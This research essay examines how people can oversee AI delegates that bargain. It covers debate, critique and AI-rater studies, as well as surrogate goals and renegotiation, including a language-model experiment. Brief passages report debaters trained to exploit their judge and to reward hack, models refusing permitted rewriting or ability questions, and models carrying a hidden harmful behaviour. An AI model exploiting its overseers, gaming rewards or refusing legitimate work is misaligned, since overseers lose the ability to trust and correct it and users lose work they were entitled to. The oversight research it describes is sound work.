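In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest when debate will help an AI judge. One model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle, a second model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the judge's score by about 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. When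 it didn't help, the critic and judge were about equally good at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to treat the criticism as one more opinion to summarise.

Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. Judges improved mostly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. That would be useful in bargaining, where accepting a reckless commitment can do far more harm than rejecting a sensible one. An overseer might change their mind about the demand for 60 percent after reading a short critique, such as "The other side may have locked in its own demand, and you can't see it until tomorrow."

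The critic must first identify the delay. In the study by Carro and colleagues, both debaters were copies of one model, so they are likely to overlook the same things. If both miss the delay, the debate will be about other matters, and the judge may become more confident. Training can also teach debaters to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues report that this happened in an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), although the training improved accuracy in mathematics. They also cite Kenton and colleagues (2026), who found less reward hacking after training with debate than after standard training on AI ratings.

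Debate may help less as the debaters improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debate and three other oversight games, including a wargame. Elasky and colleagues report that debate did best for a given gap in ability between overseer and AI, but that every method succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

AI assistance can also make people less watchful. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on safety-related tasks. With AI help, the raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose. An overseer could get better at judging ordinary haggling while missing more of the rare commitments that the assistant also misjudges.

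People may have little to add to the AI's judgement. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that the AI was wrong and humans were right on only 8.9 percent of items, and that combining their judgements improved on the AI alone by 0.4 percentage points. Those items could still matter a great deal if they included the negotiations that might end in disaster.

### Questions with no checkable answer

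All these accuracy figures depend on somebody knowing the right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) instead used subjective questions, so it could measure persuasion but not the judge's accuracy. It found that debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. A model that had learned to favour firmness might therefore argue more persuasively for a firm demand than for caution, whatever the merits of each.

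Many bargaining questions have parts that can be checked, and debate is most likely to help with the factual ones. For example, a debater may be able to point to evidence of whether a counterpart has committed itself. Developers can test forecasts of how counterparts will respond to a delegate's reputation, first in simulation and later against experience, and debate could help with these forecasts if the simulation is realistic. The debaters cannot settle how much risk the principal would accept to gain another tenth of the resource, because that depends on her values.

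Debate has had some success with politically charged facts, which people also disagree about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recorded human judges' beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to assess disputed factual claims. With debate, they reached 70.1 percent accuracy. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent. Debate's advantage over consultancy was largest for people with mainstream beliefs. A naive overseer may be more like the people debate helped less, because their starting beliefs were further from the accepted answer.

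A critique can also make people agree on matters of judgement without making them right. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are very weak evidence, but if shared critiques do have this effect, they could lead people to make the same error instead of independent ones.

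*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, the choice of true evidence can steer how the judge interprets that verdict. An overseer might correctly conclude that a counterpart rejected two offers, but wrongly infer that it never negotiates in good faith. That impression could affect how the overseer scores the delegate's next ten replies.

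Researchers could test whether debate improves strategic reasoning by adding two groups to the experiment proposed earlier with the demand game and the threat game. One group would read a debate about each reply, and the other would read a single critique. The results wouldn't show whether debate helps people decide what they value.

### Written principles and AI raters

Developers can also ask people for fewer judgements and give them longer to think about each one. Liang and colleagues describe *Constitutional AI* as a form of training on AI feedback. A language model critiques and revises responses and provides the comparisons that train a reward model, guided by principles that people write. A group of specialists could spend a week on a single sentence about commitments, whereas InstructGPT's contractors had thousands of rankings to get through.

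The principle might read, "Before making a demand that you cannot withdraw, find out whether the other side has made one." The AI rater would compare two replies and choose the one that better followed the principle. The reward model would learn from thousands of these choices, including some about negotiations that the principle's writers had not anticipated.

This corrects errors that come from haste, and it makes other errors easier to find. Critics can read a principle and argue about it, but they cannot easily find a mistaken theory of bargaining that is spread across thousands of rankings. The drawback is that a mistaken principle affects every comparison in the same way. Short rules on threats, negotiation and irreversible acts can easily be wrong in some circumstances:

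| Possible rule | When it helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Never give in to threats | Counterparts know the rule and respond to it | Many counterparts carry out threats regardless |
| Insist on a fair division | Both sides mean the same thing by "fair" | Each side considers the other's demand unfair |
| Make no binding commitments | Both sides are rushing to commit first | A conditional promise would have secured cooperation |
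| Ask a person before any irreversible act | The person knows what the AI has missed | The person shares its mistake or cannot be reached |

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how a sensible rule could backfire. To prevent misalignment, developers might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal to redirect threats towards something harmless. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot check with a human. Developers would need foresight to write such an exception, and a labeler comparing two replies would have little reason to think of it.

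Using AI raters does not by itself solve the problem of short-sighted feedback. In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues used the language model Llama-3.1-70B to play the user and provide the training ratings. When it had to rate immediately, it rewarded false claims about the products, as a misled customer might. The rater needed information about the outcome, and a principle telling it to prefer helpful advice would not have supplied that. An AI rater in bargaining would similarly need information about what the counterpart had committed to, and would have to reason correctly about what that meant.

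### Expert raters and questions about policies

Experts could help if they know about dangers that ordinary overseers miss, and they don't all have to agree. In the earlier calculation with strong optimisation, the delegate's behaviour depended on whether most overseers overlooked the harm a breakdown would cause. If 60 percent do, developers could reverse the majority by replacing a fifth of all overseers, provided the replacements judge better.

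Experts in bargaining are harder to identify. Experienced negotiators know how people react to demands, but have rarely faced a counterpart that could bind its successor overnight. They may also remember their successful firm demands more clearly than the deals that never happened. Game theorists know more about commitments, but may expect counterparts to reason better than they do. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people oversee an AI that is usually right, suggests instead identifying the most successful judges and training models to imitate how they work. To find those judges in bargaining, developers would first need problems with known answers.

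A panel could combine several kinds of expertise, though the way it decides may matter. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting gave the best results for human judges, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. When panels of similar judges discussed the question, members of a correct minority gave up their answer more often than members of a mistaken minority corrected theirs, but more varied panels showed the opposite pattern. An overseer who alone remembers how a similar negotiation collapsed might still be talked out of objecting, so it seems wise to collect votes before any discussion.

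Experts who score one reply at a time can still overlook deterrence. The trials in this section asked raters to judge single answers, steps or conversations. A policy-level question would instead ask which of two delegates they would send to the next hundred negotiations, given that counterparts will hear how the chosen delegate behaves. Treiman and colleagues found that people training an AI rely on intuition, which suggests that the question alone will not be enough, so overseers would also need figures on the threats, agreements and breakdowns that each policy produced.

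Developers would then have to turn a judgement about a policy into scores for individual replies. One way is to have the experts choose the better policy, write down the rule that distinguishes it, and let AI raters apply that rule. For instance, the experts might decide that a delegate should refuse most threats from counterparts who can observe its record, but concede to those who committed themselves before they could have known about that record. The AI raters would need evidence about which kind of counterpart the delegate was dealing with, and counterparts would have a reason to pretend to be the second kind.

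### A manual for overseers

Clifton proposed instructions on crisis bargaining in 2020 and returned to them with colleagues in 2022. The instructions could help with any of these methods. Overseers could read them before rating, and developers could give them to AI raters or critics. The Center on Long-Term Risk now plans something narrower, a checklist of simple signs that a decision might rule out safe Pareto improvements later. Its researchers would first collect scenarios in which this happens, and they intend the checklist for both AI systems and the people who work with them.

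The researchers may abandon the checklist if it turns out to address the wrong problem. A list of warning signs can't do much about a commitment race in which everyone recognises the danger but still expects to lose by waiting. The checklist may also be unnecessary if making people and AI systems aware of the alternatives would prevent most mistakes. The researchers are considering simpler measures too, such as putting good material about safe Pareto improvements into training data, and plan to test whether models behave better when such material is in the prompt.

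The human studies suggest what a broader manual should contain. It should include how often breakdowns happen and how large the losses are. It should also have overseers check whether the delegate can withdraw its demand and whether it could see the other side's position when making that demand. Overseers should record two judgments separately, what they expect the counterpart to do and how much the principal would mind a breakdown, so that a model can learn from both without confusing them.

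Even the participants in Aiyer and colleagues' replication who rejected outcome bias still showed it, so reading a manual may not change how people rate. Researchers could randomly assign overseers to work with or without the manual and train a delegate on each group's ratings. They should test both delegates in negotiations where the odds and the kinds of commitment differ from the manual's examples, because overseers who have only memorised those examples would teach their delegate little beyond them.

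## Training for behaviour that limits the damage of bad bargaining

Better feedback requires someone who knows how a delegate should bargain, and in unfamiliar conflicts there may be no such person. Developers can instead assume that the delegate will sometimes bargain badly and try to limit the damage. The most developed approach is the *safe Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves no party worse off, whatever their original strategies were.

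The idea began as a way to handle threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first wrote about it publicly in 2017. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a formal, more general version in 2022.

### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that draws threats away from what the principal cares about. In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking his business. Suppose Bob has told his AI delegate to mind Alice burning $100 as much as the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting her way. If the delegate refuses and she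 carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

The threat game from the earlier sections shows how much this can save. Conceding transfers 40 from the principal to the counterpart, while a threat that the counterpart carries out costs the principal 100 and the counterpart 10. If a delegate refuses half of all threats, each threat costs its principal 70 on average and earns the counterpart 15. If the counterpart instead threatens to burn 10 of its own money, and the delegate refuses just as often, the counterpart still earns 15 but the principal loses only 20, all of it from concessions. If threatening to burn 8 were equally effective, the counterpart would earn 16, so both sides would gain from the change.

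The surrogate goal should be unrelated to the principal's real goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives "prevent murder" as an example of a bad choice, because a death threat against the principal would target both goals. Even when the goals are unrelated, a counterpart may threaten both goals to put maximum pressure on the delegate.

### Renegotiation after a breakdown

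Surrogate goals deal with threats, while *renegotiation* deals with incompatible demands. Each party keeps its original demand but adds an instruction about what to do if the demands clash. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study this with delegates that are programs able to read each other's code. In their example, two delegates choose a time for a meeting, and the principals meet only if both delegates choose the same slot:

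| Delegates' choices | First principal gets | Second principal gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

If each delegate expects the other to give way, each insists on its own principal's favourite slot, and both principals get 0. A renegotiation program works out in advance what would happen if both delegates followed their original instructions. If the delegates would clash, and both programs propose the same better outcome, the delegates choose that outcome. Otherwise, they follow their original instructions. If both programs propose slot 3, each principal gets 1 instead of 0, without the delegates having to lower their demands or agree on whose favourite slot is fairer.

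Two delegates that each demand 60 percent of a resource could agree to simulate the war that would otherwise follow and accept the result. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat as a historical precedent, though it notes that such comparisons are imperfect. It also gives an example in which renegotiation improves the outcome but still leaves it terrible. One AI demands 50 percent of the influence over a successor's values, and the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if refused. If they renegotiate, both still try to seize control, but the second AI does not set off the device.

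Parties may be unable to agree on a compromise before anything goes wrong, even though they might prefer to, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) explain in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*. In their version of Chicken, a driver who dares while the other swerves gets 5, and the one who swerves gets 1. If each driver expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth only 3 on average, so both turn it down.

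Sauerberg and Oesterheld's solution is for the drivers to commit themselves to a substitute game with the same structure and better payoffs:

| Choices | Original payoffs | Substitute payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first driver dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second driver dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each substitute payoff is half the original plus 2.5. A driver who expects to win still expects 5, but if both are wrong, each loses 2 instead of 9. The extra value comes from the second driver conceding outright, a move that driver would never normally make, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. If only the first driver dares in the substitute game, the second concedes in the real one, and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both dare, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of the original crash and a 7 in 12 chance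 that both swerve.

This method requires binding joint commitments and assumes that the parties will play the substitute game just as they would have played the original. However, in simulations with random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made improvements much more common, and larger, than earlier methods had. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract that depends on the result, improvements exist in almost every game where the players' total payoff can vary.

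### An experiment with language models

In an experiment published in April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether a language model can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, then reviewed each one twice by hand and corrected most of them. In one scenario, ScamCo, a fraudulent company, wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the money it would have spent spreading them. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

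The aim was for the modified model to give in to the burning threat as often as the original model gave in to the ordinary one. The researchers sampled 20 answers for each scenario and compared the rates. They tried four methods:

- *Prompting* explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to treat burned money like money spent on harming the user.
- *Fine-tuning* trained the model further on example answers. In two of the three main versions, the example answer to each burning threat was an answer that a model had given to the matching ordinary threat.
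- *Three-step scaffolding* used a program to call the model in three separate conversations. The model first decided whether the text contained a burning threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally answered the rewritten text.
- *Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator* used the same three steps, but trained a model specifically for the rewriting.

Because the conversations are separate, the model sees only an ordinary threat when it decides whether to give in, so it cannot consider that the real threat is harmless.

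Fine-tuning produced the closest match, scaffolding was nearly as close, and prompting did much worse. This ranking was the same for all the models tested. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so its scaffolding results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

A delegate with a surrogate goal should otherwise behave as before. The researchers therefore tested the models on ordinary threats, on standard ability tests, and on 1,216 situations in which somebody could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat:

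| Method | Response to ordinary threats | Change when money burns without a threat | Ability scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, without written reasoning | Changed | More than 10% | Fell for some models |
| Prompting, with written reasoning | Changed | Just over 5% | Fell for some models |
| Fine-tuning | Almost unchanged | About 9% | Little or no change |
| Scaffolding | Almost unchanged | 1–5% | Little or no change |

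The percentages are rough conversions from squared differences. Scaffolding had the fewest side effects because, when the model finds no burning threat, it answers the original text as usual. Fine-tuning and scaffolding also did well on pointless threats, while prompting's results varied by model. Prompting made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but it did not have this effect on GPT-4.

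The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, two years before the paper was published, and used a GPT-4 preview from November 2023. Newer models may follow a simple prompt more reliably, so the poor result for prompting may be out of date. The advantage of hiding that the threat is harmless is less likely to disappear, because a more capable model would notice just as easily that burning money does its user no harm.

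The researchers also had to shape the behaviour they wanted the models to preserve. In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made matching trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore wrote a long prompt with examples of when to give in to a threat and when to ignore it. The experiment shows that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, but how often it gave in depended partly on this prompt.

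The experiment did not include a threatener that could choose between the two threats, so it could not show whether a real one would switch to burning money. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas in a real dispute Bob could answer hostile adverts with favourable ones. It is unclear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from the delegate with each kind of threat.

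### What overseers have to judge

To decide how often a delegate should concede, an overseer needs to know how many counterparts will carry out their threats regardless. Training a surrogate goal only requires judging whether the delegate treats two threats alike. When GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on its own answers, nobody had to judge whether giving in to ScamCo was wise, and this worked better than fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers.

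The benefit depends on which way the delegate's original policy was wrong. Suppose 60 percent of counterparts in the threat game make threats whatever the delegate does, and the rest make threats only when it pays. Also suppose that a surrogate goal successfully deflects every threat. The principal's average losses per encounter are then:

| Delegate's policy | Without a surrogate goal | With a surrogate goal |
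|---|---|---|
| Always concedes | 40 | 40 |
| Refuses half of threats | 70 | 20 |
| Always refuses | 60 | 0 |

If overseers mistakenly taught this delegate always to refuse, the surrogate goal makes that mistake harmless, but it doesn't help if they taught the delegate always to concede. Surrogate goals therefore protect better against catastrophe than against exploitation. They would also work less well than the table suggests if some counterparts committed to their threats before learning about the surrogate goal.

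Overseers still have to judge whether the two threats would cost the counterpart the same, whether they are equally credible, and whether the surrogate is harmless. These questions are difficult but narrower than how to bargain, and specialists could answer many of them before training begins. Ordinary human feedback could later undo their work. A rater who sees a delegate pay a company not to burn its own money will probably think the delegate has made a mistake and mark it down. Developers would need either to explain the surrogate goal to raters or to leave such cases out of general training, and in both cases they would need to test the delegate again afterwards.

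### Whether counterparts will believe it

A surrogate goal deflects threats only if the counterpart believes that the delegate has it. If Alice didn't believe this, she would expect Bob's delegate not to care about burned money, and would threaten to run the adverts instead.

Even a small doubt that the surrogate goal is real can make the counterpart prefer an ordinary threat. In the threat game, an ordinary threat earns the counterpart 15 on average when the delegate refuses half the time. Suppose the counterpart is 95 percent sure that the surrogate goal is real and expects the delegate to ignore the surrogate threat if it isn't. If the counterpart would lose 10 by carrying out the surrogate threat, making that threat earns it only 13.75 on average. It would switch to the surrogate threat only if that loss were below about 7.6, or below about 1.7 if it were only 80 percent sure.

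The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests compensating counterparts in this way, by having the delegate respond to a cheaper surrogate threat as it would to a more expensive ordinary one. The delegate could also care more about the surrogate goal than about the original one, but *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) points out that this weakens its bargaining position. In the paper's model, the two sides reach the Nash bargaining solution, and the target of a fully credible threat pays (T − C)/2, where T is the target's loss if the threat is carried out and C is the counterpart's. With losses of 100 and 10, the target pays 45. If the delegate values the surrogate goal at 120, it pays 55. The principal is safer from harm but pays more to avoid harm that she would not have suffered.

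A developer may also not know which threat a counterpart finds more attractive. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists this lack of information as one of two main obstacles. Spite makes this problem worse. If a counterpart values the principal's losses at a fifth of its own gains, then when it carries out the ordinary threat, it loses 10 but counts her loss of 100 as a gain of 20, for a net score of 10. Burning 10 units scores −10, so it would keep threatening her directly.

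Delegates that can inspect each other could remove some of these doubts. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that counterparts could verify the change to an AI's goals. If so, a principal who gives the AI a surrogate goal and delegates fully to it might also prove to counterparts that agreeing to a safe Pareto improvement won't make the AI bargain harder against them. For now, a scaffolding program may be easier to inspect than a fine-tuned model, but the principal could switch the program off after the inspection.

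### Choosing between improvements

Several fallback outcomes might be better than a breakdown, and the parties may disagree about which to use. One may want to settle a war by a lottery with equal odds, while the other thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning. They could then fail to agree on a fallback for the same reason they failed to agree on a settlement.

DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. They find the lowest payoff each party gets in any efficient outcome, meaning one where no party can do better without another doing worse. In the meeting game, the efficient outcomes are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the lowest payoff is 1 for each principal, which is what the fallback, slot 3, provides. They prove that, under certain assumptions, each party is at least as well off by its own estimate if it is willing to renegotiate to an outcome that gives each party at least its lowest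 payoff. A counterpart can't gain by holding out for the fallback, because the fallback is no better for it than giving way completely.

The guarantee can be modest. If two delegates could settle only by splitting a resource 60–40 one way or the other, it would give each of them 40 and leave 20 unclaimed. If they could divide the resource in any proportion, the guarantee would be zero, the lowest efficient payoff. Zero is much better than a breakdown in which each side loses 940. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that their approach cannot guarantee anything higher than the lowest efficient payoff.

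This result is useful for naively trained delegates because it doesn't require them to predict each other correctly. A delegate may wrongly believe that its counterpart will almost certainly give way, and still have no reason to reject the fallback. But it must believe that counterparts will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate. An overseer who thinks that accepting any fallback looks weak could teach the delegate that they will, and it would then refuse the fallback.

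This belief is arguably usually correct. If a delegate offers the fallback only to counterparts that don't raise their demands in response, a counterpart that raises its demands loses the fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes two problems. Counterparts may react to a crude signal, such as whether a delegate uses these methods at all, and bargain harder with any that do. And one of the 2024 paper's own programs offers the fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation. The Center thinks that making the offer conditional would fix this, but hasn't yet confirmed it formally.

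DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the parties commit independently and can read each other's programs exactly. In unpublished work, the Center has found that the main argument may not need independent commitments, but the Center still has to check this. Real delegates are large neural networks, which makes verifying what one would have done in a different situation much harder.

### Higher demands when conflict is cheap

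If breakdowns do less harm, parties have more reason to risk them. In the demand game, the principal loses 940 units in a breakdown, so a delegate that faces a 5 percent chance of breakdown should demand 50. If renegotiation reduces that loss to zero, demanding 60 yields 57 on average, so the delegate should demand more. But if the counterpart does not take part in renegotiation, demanding 60 yields only 10 on average, which leaves the principal 40 units worse off than if the delegate had demanded 50 without the safety measure.

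Higher demands also hurt the counterpart, so it may refuse to take part unless it knows that taking part won't raise them. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two versions of this condition. Under *participation independence*, a delegate makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part. Renegotiation programs meet this condition because they work out the original demands before looking for an improvement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, the delegate makes the demand it would have made if it had known from the start that the counterpart would not take part. A delegate that always demands 60 but would have demanded 50 with that knowledge meets the first condition but not the second. Researchers disagree about whether the stricter condition is necessary.

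Having the AI adopt a surrogate goal before it sets its demands may solve much of the problem. The AI then cares about the burned money, so it has as much reason to be careful as it had before adopting the goal. But if the principal sets the demands after deciding to use a surrogate goal, she knows that a failed negotiation will do her little harm, and she may tell the AI to demand more.

Developers face the same temptation during training. The Center quotes Oesterheld's warning that it would be a problem if people trained their AI systems differently because they knew surrogate goals would protect them later. A company might spend less on good bargaining feedback and then find that some counterparts ignore the surrogate goal. It should therefore choose and test the delegate's bargaining policy as if the surrogate goal did not exist.

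### The gap in the justification

A safe Pareto improvement is better than the strategy it starts from, but an unrelated strategy may be better still. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for the idea. In the threat game, a delegate that refuses half of threats loses 70 without a surrogate goal and 20 with one. But if every counterpart responds to incentives, a delegate that always refuses receives no threats and loses nothing, even without a surrogate goal. The reduction from 70 to 20 therefore gives the principal no reason to choose the delegate with the surrogate goal over the one that always refuses.

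The main reply is to find an improvement that works with any starting strategy, so that the principal can choose the policy she thinks best and add the improvement to it. If she prefers to refuse every threat, a surrogate goal protects her from counterparts that carry out their threats anyway. DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation programs can build on any program. The Center on Long-Term Risk presents this as one way to close the gap. Oesterheld discusses a related solution in which an agent decides whether to adopt a surrogate goal before making any other bargaining decisions.

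This narrows the gap, but some party may still expect to do better by staying out of an improvement that would make everyone better off if they all adopted it. The assumptions about punishment and higher demands are meant to rule this out. The gap also matters in practice because naive developers can mistake a large improvement on a bad policy for success. A developer who sees the average loss fall from 70 to 20 may never ask why the delegate was conceding half the time.

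### Postponing irreversible commitments

Developers could also train for simpler habits that need no special agreement with the counterpart. For example, a delegate could learn to check what the other side has done before making an irreversible demand. An overseer can see from a transcript whether the delegate checked, without knowing which demand would have been best.

Suppose a delegate can lock in a demand for 60 today, or wait until tomorrow, when it can see whether its counterpart has locked in the same demand. If it waits, it accepts 40 if the counterpart has locked in and settles for 50 otherwise. If it locks in today, it loses 940 if the counterpart has also locked in and gets 60 otherwise. Waiting is better whenever the chance that the counterpart has locked in is above about 1 percent.

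Counterparts can take advantage of a delegate that always waits. If they learn that it does this, they can lock in 60 every time, leaving the delegate with 40 instead of 50. That loss would be small compared with a war, but counterparts could also lock in 80 or 90. The delegate therefore needs a limit on what it will accept, and if it keeps that limit secret, the two sides may again make incompatible demands.

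An overseer who penalises every early commitment also discourages useful ones, such as conditional promises to cooperate and safe Pareto improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, and that delay could make some safe Pareto improvements impossible if they are harder to arrange once the other side has moved. It expects that AI systems advanced enough to cause a catastrophe would probably use such improvements anyway, unless earlier decisions by people or AI systems had ruled them out.

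It would be better to train the AI to postpone unconditional commitments but let it make conditional ones. Overseers could find it hard to tell the two apart. "We will withdraw if you do" is a useful condition, but "we will withdraw if you apologise for everything since 2020" may amount to an unconditional demand.

### Asking the principal first

Training a delegate to ask before an irreversible step is also simple, and an overseer can easily check whether it asked. In the demand game with a 5 percent chance of breakdown, wrongly demanding 60 instead of 50 reduces the principal's average payoff by 40 units. If the delay and attention required for each consultation amount to a loss of 2 units, asking is worthwhile as long as at least one consultation in twenty corrects the mistake.

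Consultation still fails if the principal shares the delegate's mistake or can't be reached. The delay can also do harm. A rival that sees the delegate pause may use the time to commit to its own demand, and an ally may withdraw an offer that needed an immediate answer. The principal can reduce these risks by approving some conditional commitments in advance, such as a promise to accept a fallback if the other side does too. The delegate would then consult her only about steps she hadn't already approved.

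### Training against spite and inflexibility

Some dispositions make bargaining mistakes worse. Relative rewards can produce a spiteful delegate, which may carry out a threat even when it has nothing left to gain. An inflexible delegate may keep to its demand after learning that the other side cannot back down. Training against these dispositions could reduce the harm from a bad forecast, though it would not make the delegate's forecasts more accurate.

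This kind of training might help even if a delegate turns out to be misaligned. In his talk *Plan B*, Stastny (2025) argues that some misaligned systems would do less harm than others, and says that the Center on Long-Term Risk is particularly interested in preventing spiteful and sadistic goals. In his experiments, language models with a hidden harmful behaviour gave the most harmful responses less often after being trained to prefer less harmful failures to more harmful ones, although the training never triggered the hidden behaviour. The work did not involve bargaining, and Stastny warns that the method can backfire and needs thorough testing before a laboratory uses it. Overseers could similarly train a delegate to prefer a fair settlement to walking away, and walking away to retaliation.

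Overseers would have to be careful about what they count as inflexible. In the threat game, a delegate that refuses 85 percent of threats deters every counterpart that responds to incentives. Training against stubbornness might reduce this to 75 percent, which seems a small and reasonable change, but counterparts would then gain slightly by threatening the delegate. The principal would lose an average of 85 per threat, because the delegate would still refuse most threats and the counterparts would carry them out. If a surrogate goal deflected those threats, she would lose only 10.

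It is safer to train the delegate to be flexible after demands clash than to train it to concede more beforehand. The delegate would make the same demands and refuse as often, but would accept a fallback once it was clear that both sides would otherwise lose. Overseers could reward this without deciding whether the original demand was reasonable. They would have to check that the delegate offers the fallback only to counterparts that have not raised their demands because of it. Otherwise, counterparts would have a reason to push the delegate harder.
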